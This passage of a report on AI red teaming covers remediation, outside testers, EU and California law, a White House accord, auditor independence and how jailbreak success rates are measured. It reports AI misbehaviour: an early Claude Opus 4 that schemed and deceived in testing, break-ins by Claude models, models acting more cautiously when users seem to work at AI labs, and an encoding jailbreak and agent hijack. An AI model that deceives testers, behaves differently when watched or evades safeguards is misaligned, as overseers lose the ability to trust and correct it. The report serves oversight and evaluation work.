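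Majumdar and colleagues call testing without tracked and verified fixes a performance, and they also want testing to start much earlier. They propose red teaming at seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. Starting early could reduce resistance, because it is much easier to change a design before anyone has spent a year building it. Organisations would still need to test late, since many faults appear only in the finished product.

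Red teamers don't expect an organisation to fix everything. They want it to know before release how the system could fail, and to discuss its own blind spots without looking for someone to blame. That would be hard in a company where the boss has already decided which team should win.

The best reply to the sceptics comes from Feffer and colleagues themselves, who found that red teaming in all six of their cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A person searching freely can follow up an odd answer or attack another part of the product. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft say red teaming is meant to do this, going beyond benchmarks of the model by imitating real attacks on the whole system. The contractors who tested the weather software did so and found a serious flaw. The failure came afterwards, and less red teaming would not have prevented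 it.

This reply works well for resistance, where the testers find the fault and the organisation ignores it, but less well for inertia and mediocracy, which often spoil the search itself. Even an excellent repair process cannot fix a fault that nobody looked for because it was not on the keyword list.

### What a working follow-up process requires

Financial regulators have worked out much of what should happen after a red-team test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025) applies to financial firms that have undergone a simulated cyberattack. The firm gives each finding an owner, a criticality ranking and a closing date, and looks for its root cause. One manager is responsible for the whole plan. The firm may choose not to fix a problem immediately if the risk is tolerable or the repair would cost far more than it is worth, but it must justify the decision. European Commission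 rules (2025) require firms that must undergo such tests to send the plan to the authorities within eight weeks of being notified that it is due.

An AI red team needs the same things. In the weather case, the owner would need the budget and authority to change the architecture, which a 22-year-old contractor did not have. The organisation should agree on the severity scale before testing starts, because a fault tends to look less serious the week before a launch. Each serious finding needs a deadline, and the release date should depend on it.

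A retest is essential for AI, though the ECB's guidance does not include one. A chatbot that now refuses the exact prompt in the report may still comply with a paraphrase. The people who found the fault should therefore try variations of it, and someone should check that the repair has not made the system refuse harmless requests or fail in a new way. Feffer and colleagues' checklist for red teams covers who is in charge of a repair and how the organisation will judge whether it worked.

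Some faults cannot be fully fixed. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have studied images designed to fool classifiers for over a decade, with little progress on preventing the problem. When a fault can't be fully fixed, the system's owner has to add other safeguards around the model, record the remaining risk, and perhaps restrict what the system can do.

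Data from Cobalt, a company that sells security testing, suggest that follow-up on test findings is weak. According to Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse*, its customers resolved only 38.4% of high-risk findings in AI systems, compared with 77.3% for application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which programs exchange data. The AI figure had risen by 17 percentage points in a year. The report behind these figures covers tests at more than 2,700 organisations (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*), but Cobalt's customers are not a random sample. Part of the gap may exist because nobody yet knows how to fix some of the AI faults.

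The other steps can all fail if nobody has the authority to delay a release. Someone not responsible for the launch date should be able to hold back a system with a serious unresolved finding, and an executive who overrules them should have to sign a written reason. Sinha and colleagues also want AI red teams to adopt formal rules of engagement, as security teams do. These could state in advance who may stop a test and on what grounds, so that a boss who wants the blue team to win would have to put that in writing.

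## Outside testers and auditors, from company choice to legal duty

Outside testers do not report to the manager who has promised a launch date, so they can pass on bad news more easily. But the developer usually decides what they may examine, how long they get and who sees their findings. Until recently, developers also decided whether to invite outsiders at all. The European Union and California have turned parts of this into legal duties, and in September 2026 six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors.

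These outsiders do three different jobs. Contracted red teamers are specialists whom a developer hires to attack a model. Government institutes test models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards at public expense. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Programme auditors examine the organisation itself. The arrangements vary, but typically look like this:

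| | Contracted red teamers | Government institutes | Programme auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, often before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Much the same, by agreement with the developer | Policies, records and staff, and perhaps the model |
| Time | Days or weeks | Days or weeks | Repeated visits over months or years |
| Who pays | The developer | Taxpayers | The organisation under audit |
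| Right to publish | Rarely without the developer's consent | Some, within the terms of the agreement | The client usually decides who sees the report |
| Power over release | None | None | None, unless the board or a law acts on the report |

The time testers have affects what they find. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, when it had previously given them months. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work.

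### Government testing before release

Unlike contractors, government institutes don't need the developer's next contract, and they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that a company could not legally obtain. But their access depends on agreements that a developer can decline to sign. CAISI's predecessor reached the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The newsletter Superintelligence reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements, and that Microsoft signed a deliberately broader one with the UK institute on the same day. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House was pressing Meta to join them by June 2026.

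On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), the leading role in testing the hacking ability of AI models. According to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, a group of agencies led by the NSA develops a classified benchmark of this ability, and the NSA's director decides which scores make a model a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

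The White House finished the framework for these tests in early August, a few weeks after the OpenAI break-in, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not publish the document, the metrics or a starting date. The framework was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

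Keeping a hacking benchmark secret is reasonable, because attackers could learn from it and developers could train their models to do well on it. Secrecy about the testing procedure is harder to defend, because it prevents outsiders from knowing which models went through the tests or what the government does with a bad result. Ropes & Gray also point out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross a classified threshold.

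An institute can easily lose its access to models. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from the British institute, according to Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model there for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By October 11 the administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The British testers had done nothing to cause either decision. Britain has not given its institute a legal right to examine models sold in the country, which would have made its access more secure.

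### Releases that outsiders changed

The clearest public case of an outside tester warning against a release is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical document published with the model in May 2025. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested an early version and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even within Anthropic. Anthropic did not release that version. It traced much of the problem to the model's readiness to follow harmful instructions, and released a later version trained to resist them.

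This is how a release review is supposed to work when testers find a fault. Still, Anthropic was already developing later versions and might have corrected the fault anyway. Anthropic itself also judged that the final model no longer raised the same concern, so the public never got Apollo's verdict on the released model.

Government testers have changed safeguards too. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that the British and American institutes had tested prototypes of the filters it uses to block dangerous requests. The testers found a "universal" jailbreak, a technique that works for many forbidden requests. It hid harmful exchanges by encoding them. Anthropic redesigned the filters to address that whole class of attack, not just the one example.

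OpenAI published a similar account the same month. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and tested it again after release. OpenAI's engineers at first thought two flaws in the software were harmless because of other protections. CAISI combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is good evidence that outsiders find flaws that insiders dismiss, though the fixes came after customers already had the product.

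All three accounts come from the developers, who choose which cases to disclose. An outsider whose warning a company ignored would often need that company's permission to say so. There seems to be no public case of an outside tester's objection permanently stopping a release. Developers may be able to fix most faults in time, or they may rarely abandon a product because of an outsider's opinion, but the public record does not show which.

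### Adversarial testing as a duty in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and protect their models against theft and attack.

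The article does not require the testers to be outsiders. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring this. Companies sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

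Under that chapter, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, examine a model. A company may skip this step if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find anyone suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations.

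The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on serious incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Before release, a signatory must decide whether the remaining systemic risk is acceptable, and may not go ahead if it is not. This is the closest any of these texts comes to requiring a result. But the company writes its own criteria for "acceptable", much as it does in a frontier safety framework, and the release does not need the Commission's approval.

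These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. For models put on the market before the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. None of the testers in the table above has such powers. The Commission would normally use these powers after a model is on sale, however, and four months is too short to judge how willing it will be to use them.

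### Publication and incident reports in California

California relies mainly on disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

SB 53 requires such a company to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company tests for catastrophic capabilities, how it uses the results in release decisions, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. But if its framework promises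 red teaming before every release, releasing a model without it breaks the law as well as the company's policy. The law therefore prohibits one kind of decoupling but lets the company decide how much to promise.

An earlier draft would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030. Legislators removed that before they passed the bill.

The law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, covering harm from a catastrophic risk, death or bodily injury caused by stolen or tampered model weights or by loss of control, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The four break-ins by Claude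 models probably do not qualify, since nobody is known to have suffered physical harm and the models were not trying to deceive Anthropic, but regulators would surely want to know about near misses like these.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, defends the law's general approach. AI changes so fast that detailed rules may soon be wrong, while waiting to regulate may leave people exposed. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the evidence, which is then used to inform later rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and to build up the evaluators who could check what companies tell it, since the state has little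 means of verification without them.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered by the main duties. For the largest companies, the embarrassment of a public case would matter far more than the fine.

Taken together, the legal and voluntary rules differ mainly in how much they leave to the developer.

| | Is testing required? | Is disclosure required? | Is a particular result required? |
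|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, including adversarial testing | Serious incidents, to regulators | Companies must reduce systemic risks, but there is no pass mark |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | Yes, usually with outside evaluators too | Framework and model reports, to regulators | The risk must be acceptable by the company's own criteria |
| SB 53 | Only as far as the company's framework promises it | Framework and model summaries to the public, incidents to the state | No |
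| White House Accord | Monitoring, plus an outside assessment of the controls | Reports to a committee of the board | Companies must fix the issues found, but there is no pass mark |

### The White House Accord

The accord in the last row follows voluntary commitments that leading developers made to President Biden's administration in July 2023. The first was "internal and external red-teaming" of their models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited the commitments to models more powerful than any then available, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered much the same issues. The 2023 text concentrated on testing models, while the new accord also calls for testing the controls around them.

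President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

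This arrangement resembles how banks and listed companies control financial risk. It also responds to the summer's accidents, since the first layer includes making sure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Microsoft is not among the six.

The accord is about two pages long and creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. By mid-October the White House and some leading developers had also released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment as a path towards self-regulation but finds that it leaves important questions open.

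The accord itself had no timetable until December 3, when the six signatories (with SpaceX now standing in for xAI) agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company forms an internal safety team, hires an external auditor, and announces a roadmap for its technical controls.
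- By January 31, 2027, each has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a meeting of the independent board committee.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order is also odd, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they are required to have standards to audit against. An auditor hired early could help write better standards, but would then be assessing its own work.

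The auditor's job is also unclear. The White House statement has the companies hiring one "to monitor model safety", according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But in the September text, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. Monitoring requires people who understand models and can watch one continuously. Assessing controls is closer to ordinary audit, and a firm could do it well without finding a jailbreak.

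Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord's largest gap is that it does not specify who may act as an auditor, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and would profit from stricter rules about who can do it, but the objection is sound because, under the accord, a developer could hire a firm that helped design its controls, limit the scope of the audit, and truthfully announce that it had passed an outside audit.

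Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, publish their methods and what they left out, and have someone else review the quality of their work. She also reports a new offering from the US accountants' professional body and the AI certification company AIUC, which combines a standard audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. The repetition matters because an audited AI product can change within days, as the ChatGPT and Grok updates showed.

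### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

An auditor whom the client chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because the client can choose someone else next year. Environmental auditing provides unusually good evidence that this matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally hired its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants began to pollute less.

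The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from payment alone. Its methods would also be harder to apply to AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, but there is no agreed way to measure a model's safety. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, random assignment might also send the wrong specialist. It would be more practical for the six signatories to pay into a common fund and let somebody else choose the auditors, which would at least stop a company from replacing a strict auditor.

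Evaluators still depend on the company they study even when they take no fee. METR took no money for its study of Anthropic, but Anthropic decided what to redact, and evaluators also need companies to invite them back.

In an essay on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed instead that frontier companies permanently host outside evaluators, partly so that others could verify an agreed slowdown in AI development. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would get about as much access as its own risk teams and could publish what they found. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations, announced in November, follow a similar idea.

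The main argument for embedding evaluators is that the most important evidence is inside the company. A tester who gets a finished model for two weeks cannot learn that managers overruled a colleague, that a monitor failed, or that staff removed a safety exercise from training. An embedded evaluator might hear about such things while there is still time to object.

The critics in Krywko's article think the same closeness would impair the evaluators' judgement. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects people with a company badge and a desk to make friends there and become reluctant to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrust the companies' right to redact. Edwards expects companies to decide what to redact on political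 and commercial grounds, whatever the written rule.

But Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million documents can be as useless as none. That access is hard to provide unless auditors spend a lot of time in the company. The risk of capture would be lower if auditors rotated every few months, an outside colleague reviewed their conclusions, and a third party ruled on disputed redactions, though each measure would also reduce the familiarity that makes embedding useful.

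Evaluators can also depend on developers in a subtler way, through their careers. Those who may want a job at a developer in two years have a reason to be tactful now, regardless of who currently pays them. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report about verifying companies' claims, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works for the California office that receives incident reports. These moves are not improper, and a field this small can hardly avoid them.

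Even a fully independent evaluator working inside the company may see slightly better behaviour than a customer would, because models can respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The change has become harder to detect because newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person, as older models' reasoning sometimes did.

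Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour in ordinary use, when nothing signals a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such samples do not reveal new problems before they happen. Evaluators probably need both these samples and tests that look for problems in advance. That requires access to the model and to real conversations, which raises privacy problems. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports similar doubts about the field's science and independence, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators.

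## How adversarial tests are scored, with the AILuminate benchmark as the case

An outside tester's report usually covers one company's model, and the tester picks prompts and methods to suit that model. A reader comparing two such reports can't tell whether a difference comes from the models or from the tests. A benchmark is meant to solve this by giving every model the same prompts and having the same judge mark the answers.

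AILuminate is one of the largest AI safety benchmarks of this kind. MLCommons, a nonprofit industry association already known for its tests of computing performance, launched it on December 4, 2024. At the time, companies had "no standardized way of evaluating product safety", according to MLCommons' president, Peter Mattson, in insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). MLCommons has since tested 109 models with AILuminate and its offshoots. People from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have taken part in the working group behind AILuminate, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Their involvement makes companies more likely to accept the results, but it also means that developers help write the test for their own models.

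### Prompts, judge and grades

*AILuminate* (Ghosh et al., 2025) introduced version 1.0 of the safety benchmark, which covers twelve hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice (such as medical or financial). Each language has more than 24,000 prompts. Half are public so that developers can practise on them. MLCommons keeps the other half private for the official test, because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass it. Some prompts imitate a naive user, and others imitate someone who knows the subject and asks explicitly.

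All the prompts in this test of "ordinary use" concern something hazardous, so a failure rate of 10% doesn't mean that 10% of everyday conversations go wrong. The prompts are ordinary only in that nobody has disguised them to get past the model's safeguards.

The model answers each prompt once, with no follow-up. A group of AI models that MLCommons tuned for this task then labels each answer as violating or non-violating, and people check a sample of the labels. The share of violating answers determines the grade. The top grade has a fixed limit, while the other grades depend on how the system compares with a reference system that MLCommons chose. The last column of the table gives the resulting boundaries in the draft jailbreak benchmark, which uses the same scale.

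| Grade | Violating answers compared with the reference system | Violating answers in the draft jailbreak benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fixed limit | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half as many | 0.1% to 7.7% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times as many | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times as many | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | More than three times as many | Over 46.3% |

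These boundaries imply that the reference system gave violating answers to about 15.4% of the prompts. A system can therefore be rated "Good" while failing on more than one in five hazardous prompts. MLCommons uses "Good" to mean that a system is currently competitive with other general-purpose chatbots, a much weaker claim than most buyers would assume. Because the scale is relative, an unchanged chatbot may drop a grade if MLCommons picks a safer reference system next year.

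### The same prompts under attack

*Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which each system first answered 1,200 of the public prompts unchanged. A program then rewrote every prompt using each of a set of publicly known attack methods, and the same judge marked the new answers. The main score is the "resilience gap", the share of safe answers without attacks minus the share with attacks.

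Across 39 text systems, the average share of safe answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack, so the share of violating answers roughly doubled. Every system scored worse. According to MLCommons' official results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 29 systems lost one grade, six lost two and four kept theirs. None was graded above "Good" under attack.

| Hazard | Safe answers without attacks | Safe answers under attack | Change in points |
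|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% | −25.7 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.9% | 56.4% | −23.5 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.9% | 58.7% | −15.2 |
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | −6.4 |
| All twelve hazards | 79.9% | 60.1% | −19.8 |

The score for sexual content fell least, but it was already the lowest by a clear margin. Without attacks, the share of safe answers ranged from 59% to 89% across the twelve hazards. Under attack, the range was 53% to 66%, so the systems lost most of the extra protection they had on topics such as hate.

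Goel and colleagues also tested five systems that accept a picture together with text. Their average fell from 83.3% to 58.0%, but this result is based on only two attack methods. One method succeeded on every prompt against one system and on none against another, so the average is a poor guide to any particular product.

The choice of attack methods matters for the text systems too. Each method counts equally in the score, although the two strongest had a large effect and the weakest had almost none. Adding a few more weak methods would have made all 39 systems look more resilient. A real attacker would drop the methods that don't work. Goel and colleagues accept that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and they say the benchmark does not assess risk for this reason. They describe the methods only to the systems' owners, which is sensible but leaves outsiders unable to judge whether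 the selection resembles what attackers do.

The systems were also a convenience sample. The team started from a public ranking of the top 100 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and skipped any that failed to run properly. The results are anonymous and do not cover the closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run on their own computers.

MLCommons called this version a draft. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) published a new method for classifying attacks, intended to make such tests easier to reproduce and defend. The full version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), followed in October, with contributors from organisations including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Alan Turing Institute. The draft's scores are for open models from the summer of 2025, so they are a poor guide to current products.

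### Three ways to misread an attack success rate

An attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour, given a stated set of attempts and a stated way of judging them. The 39.9% of violating answers under attack is one example. People often quote such figures without saying which attempts were made or how they were judged, which makes the figures hard to interpret.

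The number of attempts has the largest effect on the reported success rate. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With a 1% chance per attempt and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A company and a critic could therefore truthfully report rates of 1% and 63% for the same model, if the company counts single attempts and the critic counts sets of 100.

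Treating repeated attempts as independent is a strong assumption. Suppose one model complies with each forbidden request 1% of the time, and another always complies with one request in 100 and never with the other 99. Both have a success rate of 1% on a single attempt. After 100 attempts at each request, the first model has complied at least once with about 63% of the requests, while the second is still at 1%. A tester can't calculate the rate for repeated attempts from the single-attempt rate without knowing how the failures are spread across requests, and so has to run the repeated attempts.

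The judge is another source of error. Say that a model really fails on 2% of requests, and that the judge catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 5% of the safe answers. The reported rate is then

0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%.

The reported failure rate of 6.7% is more than three times the true rate of 2%, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged answers are harmless. False alarms dominate because there are so many more safe answers to misjudge. They also hide improvement. If engineers halve the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to about 5.9%, and a manager might conclude that the repair had hardly worked. Someone who knows the judge's error rates can recover the true rate by subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate from the reported rate and dividing by 0.85, the difference between the rates at which the judge flags unsafe and safe answers. But this works only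 if the error rates are accurate for the answers being scored.

If a system has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 1%, by the same rule as for the bank's chatbot. At that rate, a million similar requests could produce 10,000 failures. If the judge misses one failure in ten, the bound rises to about 1.1%. The bound also holds only if the trials resemble real requests, which a red team's prompts rarely do.

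### The judge in the jailbreak benchmark

Goel and colleagues are unusually open about how often their judge is wrong. They tested five candidate judges on 921 answers with known correct labels, after adapting this set to include every attack method. The last column below applies the formula from the previous example to a system whose true rate of violating answers is 10%.

| Candidate judge | Violations missed | Safe answers wrongly flagged | Rate it would report for a true rate of 10% |
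|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen) | 17.1% | 29.7% | 35% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 3% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 77% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 18% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 23% |

The same system's reported rate could thus range from 3% to 77%, depending on the judge. MLCommons chose the first candidate because it considers a missed violation worse than a false alarm. It says this accuracy would not be acceptable in a full version, but argues that the judge's results are stable and that the grades are relative. If the judge flags too many answers from every system, it flags too many from the reference system too, and the errors partly cancel out.

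The errors cancel out only if the judge errs at the same rate on every set of answers, and it seems not to. On the 921 test answers, it wrongly flagged 29.7% of the safe ones. At that rate, it would report about 30% violations even for a perfectly safe system, but it flagged only 20.1% of the answers to the unmodified prompts. Its false-alarm rate must therefore be lower on those answers, which is plausible because answers to rewritten prompts are probably harder to judge.

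Some of the measured fall in safety under attack may come from the judge's errors. If the error rates from the test set hold for the answers under attack, the true share of violating answers there was (39.9 − 29.7) ÷ (82.9 − 29.7), or about 19%, rather than the measured 39.9%. The test set is small and may not resemble the full results, so 19% isn't a reliable estimate either. Attacks very probably do make these systems less safe, but the size of the effect is far more uncertain than a figure like 19.8 points makes it seem.

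### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a difference between two attack success rates supports a conclusion about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger. The researchers all work at Microsoft, which publishes such rates itself. They treat a success rate like the result of a medical trial, as an estimate of something more general that the tester can't observe directly. Comparing two rates makes sense if both estimate the same kind of quantity, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each estimates it well, which they call measurement validity.

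Some research on jailbreaks compares success rates that were measured too differently for the comparison to be valid. In a study by Huang and co-authors that the Microsoft team re-examined, a new attack method had a success rate of 89% and an established one had 31%. But the new method counted as successful if the best of 392 answers was harmful, whereas the established method got a single answer per request. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

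Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much of an attack's success repetition alone could explain. They took 160 requests from another study and put them, unaltered, to one of the models that study had rated safest. Under one configuration, 83% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 50 attempts. In the original study, the best of the 17 attack methods had reached 88% on that model, and most had stayed below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repetition may account for a good part of the attack methods' apparent success.

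Even if two testers allow the same number of attempts, their prompts may not measure what they think. The 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but some were innocent, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, the Microsoft team found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. A model that helpfully answers such harmless requests gets a bad safety score, even though it should answer them.

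Two systems with the same failure rate can get different scores even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true failure rate of 50% and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. Because the judge tends to miss failures in one system and raise false alarms about the other, the reported rates are 46% and 60%. In real results by Andriushchenko and co-authors, which the Microsoft team cites, changing the judge reversed the order of two Anthropic models. A judge that followed fixed rules scored Claude Haiku at 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 40%, while a judge based on ChatGPT scored them at 64% and 36%.

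Testers should state exactly what counts as success, which requests the test is meant to represent and what the attacker is allowed to do. They should also check the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method. The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark does well on coherence, because every system gets the same prompts, attacks and number of tries. It does less well on validity, because MLCommons gives only one pair of error rates for its judge across all systems. A system could gain or lose a grade just because it refuses in an unusual style.

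According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the team behind MLCommons' first safety benchmark listed faults in 2024 that could give people a false sense of safety, and more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing them for AILuminate. The list inspired BenchRisk, a method for assessing how benchmarks can mislead.

Conversation length still limits what these tests can show. A report by Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single prompts with longer conversations for 15 models. In the longer conversations, the attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by almost 35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite. Cisco has an interest in showing that standard tests miss something, but shifts this large in both directions suggest that a ranking based on single prompts may not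 hold for longer conversations.

### Retesting one system and ranking companies

The score is most dependable when an organisation uses it to retest one system under fixed conditions. The bank from the earlier example could keep the same prompts, number of attempts, judge version and chatbot configuration, and run the test before and after every change. The judge will make much the same errors both times, so a clear rise in the failure rate is a good reason to hold back an update. Microsoft followed this logic when it tested its image generators layer by layer.

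A repair can change the form of the answers as well as their content, for instance by making refusals longer, and this may affect the judge's scores in such a retest. A person should therefore check a sample of answers from each version. The bank should also withhold some prompts from the engineers who make the repairs, or they may improve the results on the test prompts without fixing the underlying fault. The jailbreak draft drew on MLCommons' public practice prompts, so its scores have this weakness.

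Small differences in the score mean little because, with 1,200 prompts and a failure rate of 20%, chance can move the result by about two percentage points in either direction. For a single hazard, with about 100 prompts, chance can move it by nearly eight. The score also indicates the direction of a change more reliably than its size, as the example of the halved failure rate showed.

Comparing different companies' models is also reasonable if one tester runs them all under the same conditions and checks the judge on each. In July 2026 the safety organisation FAR.AI made such a comparison in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It estimated what it would cost an attacker to defeat the safeguards of four leading models and found that the cost differed more than a hundredfold between them.

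The rates in companies' own reports are a poor basis for ranking them, because each developer chooses the prompts, the number of attempts and the judge, and decides whether to test the bare model or the product with its filters on. A careful company that lets its red team try 100 times will look worse than a careless one that stops after the first refusal. Readers usually can't correct for these differences. Chouldechova and colleagues found that even research papers often leave the definition of the rate unclear, and that nobody can correct the comparison afterwards unless the testers kept very detailed records.

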